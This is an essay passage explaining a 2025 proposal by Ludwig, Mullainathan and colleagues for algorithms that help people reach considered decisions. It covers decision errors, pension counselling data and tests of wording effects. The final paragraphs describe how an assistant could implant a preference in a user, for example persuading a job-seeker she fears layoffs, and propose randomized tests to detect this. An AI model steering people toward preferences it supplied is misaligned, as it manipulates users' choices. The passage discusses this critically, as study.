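Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped write *The Inversion Problem*, have since proposed that algorithms could help people work out what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), they and their colleagues define the goal as the decision a person would make if she had all the information available at the time, understood it and thought it through. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgments.

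If *D* is her actual decision and *D*\* is the considered one, her error is *D* − *D*\*. Ludwig and colleagues use this error to compare existing approaches. Leaving people alone assumes that the error is close to zero. Nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, assume that everyone errs in the same direction. Recommenders assume that the errors average out among similar people. None of these assumptions holds for people who read job adverts at midnight, since some of them should apply for more jobs and others should stop reading and sleep.

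An algorithm could instead explain the options, provide forecasts and point out common reasoning errors. This approach is based mainly on Save More Tomorrow, a pension programme in which workers could discuss their savings with a consultant. Of the 315 workers offered a meeting, 286 accepted. Of those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. People in different circumstances could therefore make different decisions.

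The consultant was human, however, and there is less evidence for algorithms. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a minor offence failed to appear, and a clearer form reduced this by 7 percentage points. Ludwig and colleagues show that a language model can rewrite the old form clearly, and that GPT-4o tells a user with the airline problem to ignore the money already spent. They don't test whether people who receive this help make better decisions.

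The proposal works well even when people don't know their own motives, because it requires a considered choice, not an explanation of past behaviour. The woman could compare the pay, hours and security of two jobs without working out why she was awake reading adverts. But Ludwig and colleagues accept that people may not know their preferences, may struggle to express them, or may be wrong about them, and an assistant that helped her compare jobs would face all three difficulties.

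Ludwig and colleagues also suggest a way to deal with the effects of wording. Researchers could give a random sample of users new suggestions and descriptions of the same choice, and see whether they change their minds. Users who don't may have reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect. One reason is that users may have already adopted an assistant's suggestions. If an assistant has convinced the woman that she is afraid of losing her job, she may choose the safer job however the question is worded. Stubbornness would produce the same result. Someone who does change her mind may have learned something useful from the new description.

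A harder test would give similar people different opening suggestions. An assistant could tell half of a group of midnight readers that they seem worried about layoffs and the other half that they seem underpaid, then help all of them think through their options. If both halves make similar choices, the suggestion probably did not decide the outcome. If the first half mostly looks for safer jobs and the second mostly asks for raises, the assistant has given them a preference instead of helping them find their own.
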